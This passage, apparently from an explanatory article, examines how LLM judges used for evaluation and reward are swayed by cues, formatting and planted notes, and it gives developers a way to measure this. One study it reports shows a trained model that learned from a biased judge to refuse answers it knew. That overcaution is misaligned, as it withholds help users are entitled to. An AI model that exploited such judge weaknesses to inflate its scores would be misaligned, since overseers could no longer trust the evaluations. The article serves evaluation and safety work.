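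The unexplained part may not be error, since a judge might reasonably give more weight to correctness on one question and to style on another. The study had no gold labels to check this. But a developer who reads the five criteria would not learn what the verdicts mostly depended on, so a cue could easily influence them unnoticed.

After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, the criteria appeared to explain almost all of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Some of the increase in explained variation may come from averaging, since random errors in hundreds of verdicts largely cancel. The error from a cue that favours one system does not cancel, however many questions the benchmark has, so a stable ranking is no evidence that the judge was unaffected by such a cue. In a separate check,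 having the judge score the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably, but the change was shared across the models and their order again stayed the same.

RAND, a research organisation, has built an open-source library for finding such problems before an evaluation. It takes labelled answers, alters them in controlled ways, lets a person review the alterations and then measures how often a judge gives the expected verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and found that none was reliable on every benchmark. The table shows the average percentage of expected verdicts on student essays (Persuade) and two safety benchmarks.

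| Change to the answer | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, identical copy | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35.0–52.5 | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting generally disrupt judges more than changes in wording. The HarmBench results fit this conclusion, but the FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. On Persuade, where judges scored items from 1 to 6, they matched the expected score on only 37.5% of identical copies, so the low figures for formatting changes may have little to do with formatting. Each test had only about 10 to 16 items, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

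A fourth test used transcripts of agents at work, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet. Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 transcripts correctly, but Opus missed 5 of 16 violations and Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of 16 acceptable transcripts. Equally accurate judges can therefore produce very different pass rates. If these error rates held for a system with a true pass rate of 70%, the measured rate would be 75% with Opus as the judge and 56% with Gemini.

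### What a model learns from a biased judge

When a judge supplies the reward in training, its errors can carry over into the trained model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was strict and tended to reject answers about former states such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of such states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former states' capitals that it had answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused,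 so training had affected whether it answered much more than whether it could name the capital.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts of a more lenient version of the judge and changed only the 12 verdicts on former states. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about those states' capitals when all 12 answers earned the reward, and 90% when none did. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because most of them rejected the same answers. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the problem.

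A grader's mistakes about individual answers mostly affected only the questions on which they occurred. Preferences about form had wider effects, and in all eight runs, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers wrote longer answers to new questions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives similar examples of models that wrote longer answers, with more bold text and more paragraphs, after training on an uncorrected reward model's choices.

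Yue and Vance studied the judge's own uncertainty and preferences rather than notes planted in its prompt, and they used small models that gave short answers. But their results suggest that the most dangerous cues in training are those the model being trained can easily reproduce, such as length, tone or formatting. A note attached to random answers is less dangerous because it gives that model nothing general to learn.

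Text written to sway a judge can do more harm than an incidental cue. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests safety judges under both conditions.

### A test for a particular pipeline

A developer can measure these risks with a few hundred labelled cases. The first step is to list everything the judge receives, working from prompts the pipeline has sent, because the template may not show names, earlier scores or comments that other software inserts. The list should record how often each item appears and whether it appears for every system or only some.

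Next, the developer takes answers with reliable labels, both good and bad, from each system under comparison. The judge grades them without the item, again without it to measure noise, and then with it. Bad answers need particular attention because they may be rare in ordinary use, as in the Singapore study, and a small sample would say little about t. The results give s and t with and without the item, and the expected change in the reported pass rate is

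change = f × [(1 − p) × fall in t − p × fall in s],

where f is the share of prompts that contain the item. If a note appears in a quarter of prompts and lowers t by 20 points for a system with p = 0.70, the reported rate rises by 0.25 × 0.30 × 20 = 1.5 points.

The developer then compares this change with the margin the decision depends on. In the earlier example, the better system led by 2.8 reported points, so a note that raised its rival's reported rate by 1.5 points would not change the order, but one that appeared in half the prompts would reverse it. The measurement is also uncertain. If the note changes about a tenth of the verdicts on 200 bad answers, the fall in t has a margin of error of about 4 points. This adds about 1.3 points of uncertainty to the reported rate if every prompt contains the note. When the margin is too small to support the decision, the developer can remove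 the item, collect more labels or make a weaker claim.

Different uses tolerate different losses:

| Use of the verdicts | Can usually tolerate | Cannot tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems that are far apart | A similar shift for every system | A cue for one system that outweighs the reported gap |
| Choosing between two close systems | Random errors, given enough items | Even a weak cue for one system |
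| Publishing a pass rate | Errors measured on realistic prompts | A cue missing from the labelled cases, even if all systems share it |
| Picking the best of several attempts | A note that applies equally to all attempts | Length, tone or claims that differ between attempts |
| Screening for dangerous behaviour | False alarms, if people review them | A cue that makes the judge miss more failures |
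| Training a model | A few isolated wrong approvals | Errors that follow a topic or style |

Screening needs the most caution because missed failures don't show up in the results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. One batch had a reported failure rate of 0%, but according to the paper, such a figure puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human checks. The correction formula can't help because there are no detected failures to scale up.

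The developer should repeat the test whenever the judge, the prompt or the systems under comparison change. A stronger judge may be less biased but still unsafe to use unchecked. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of a small Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge.
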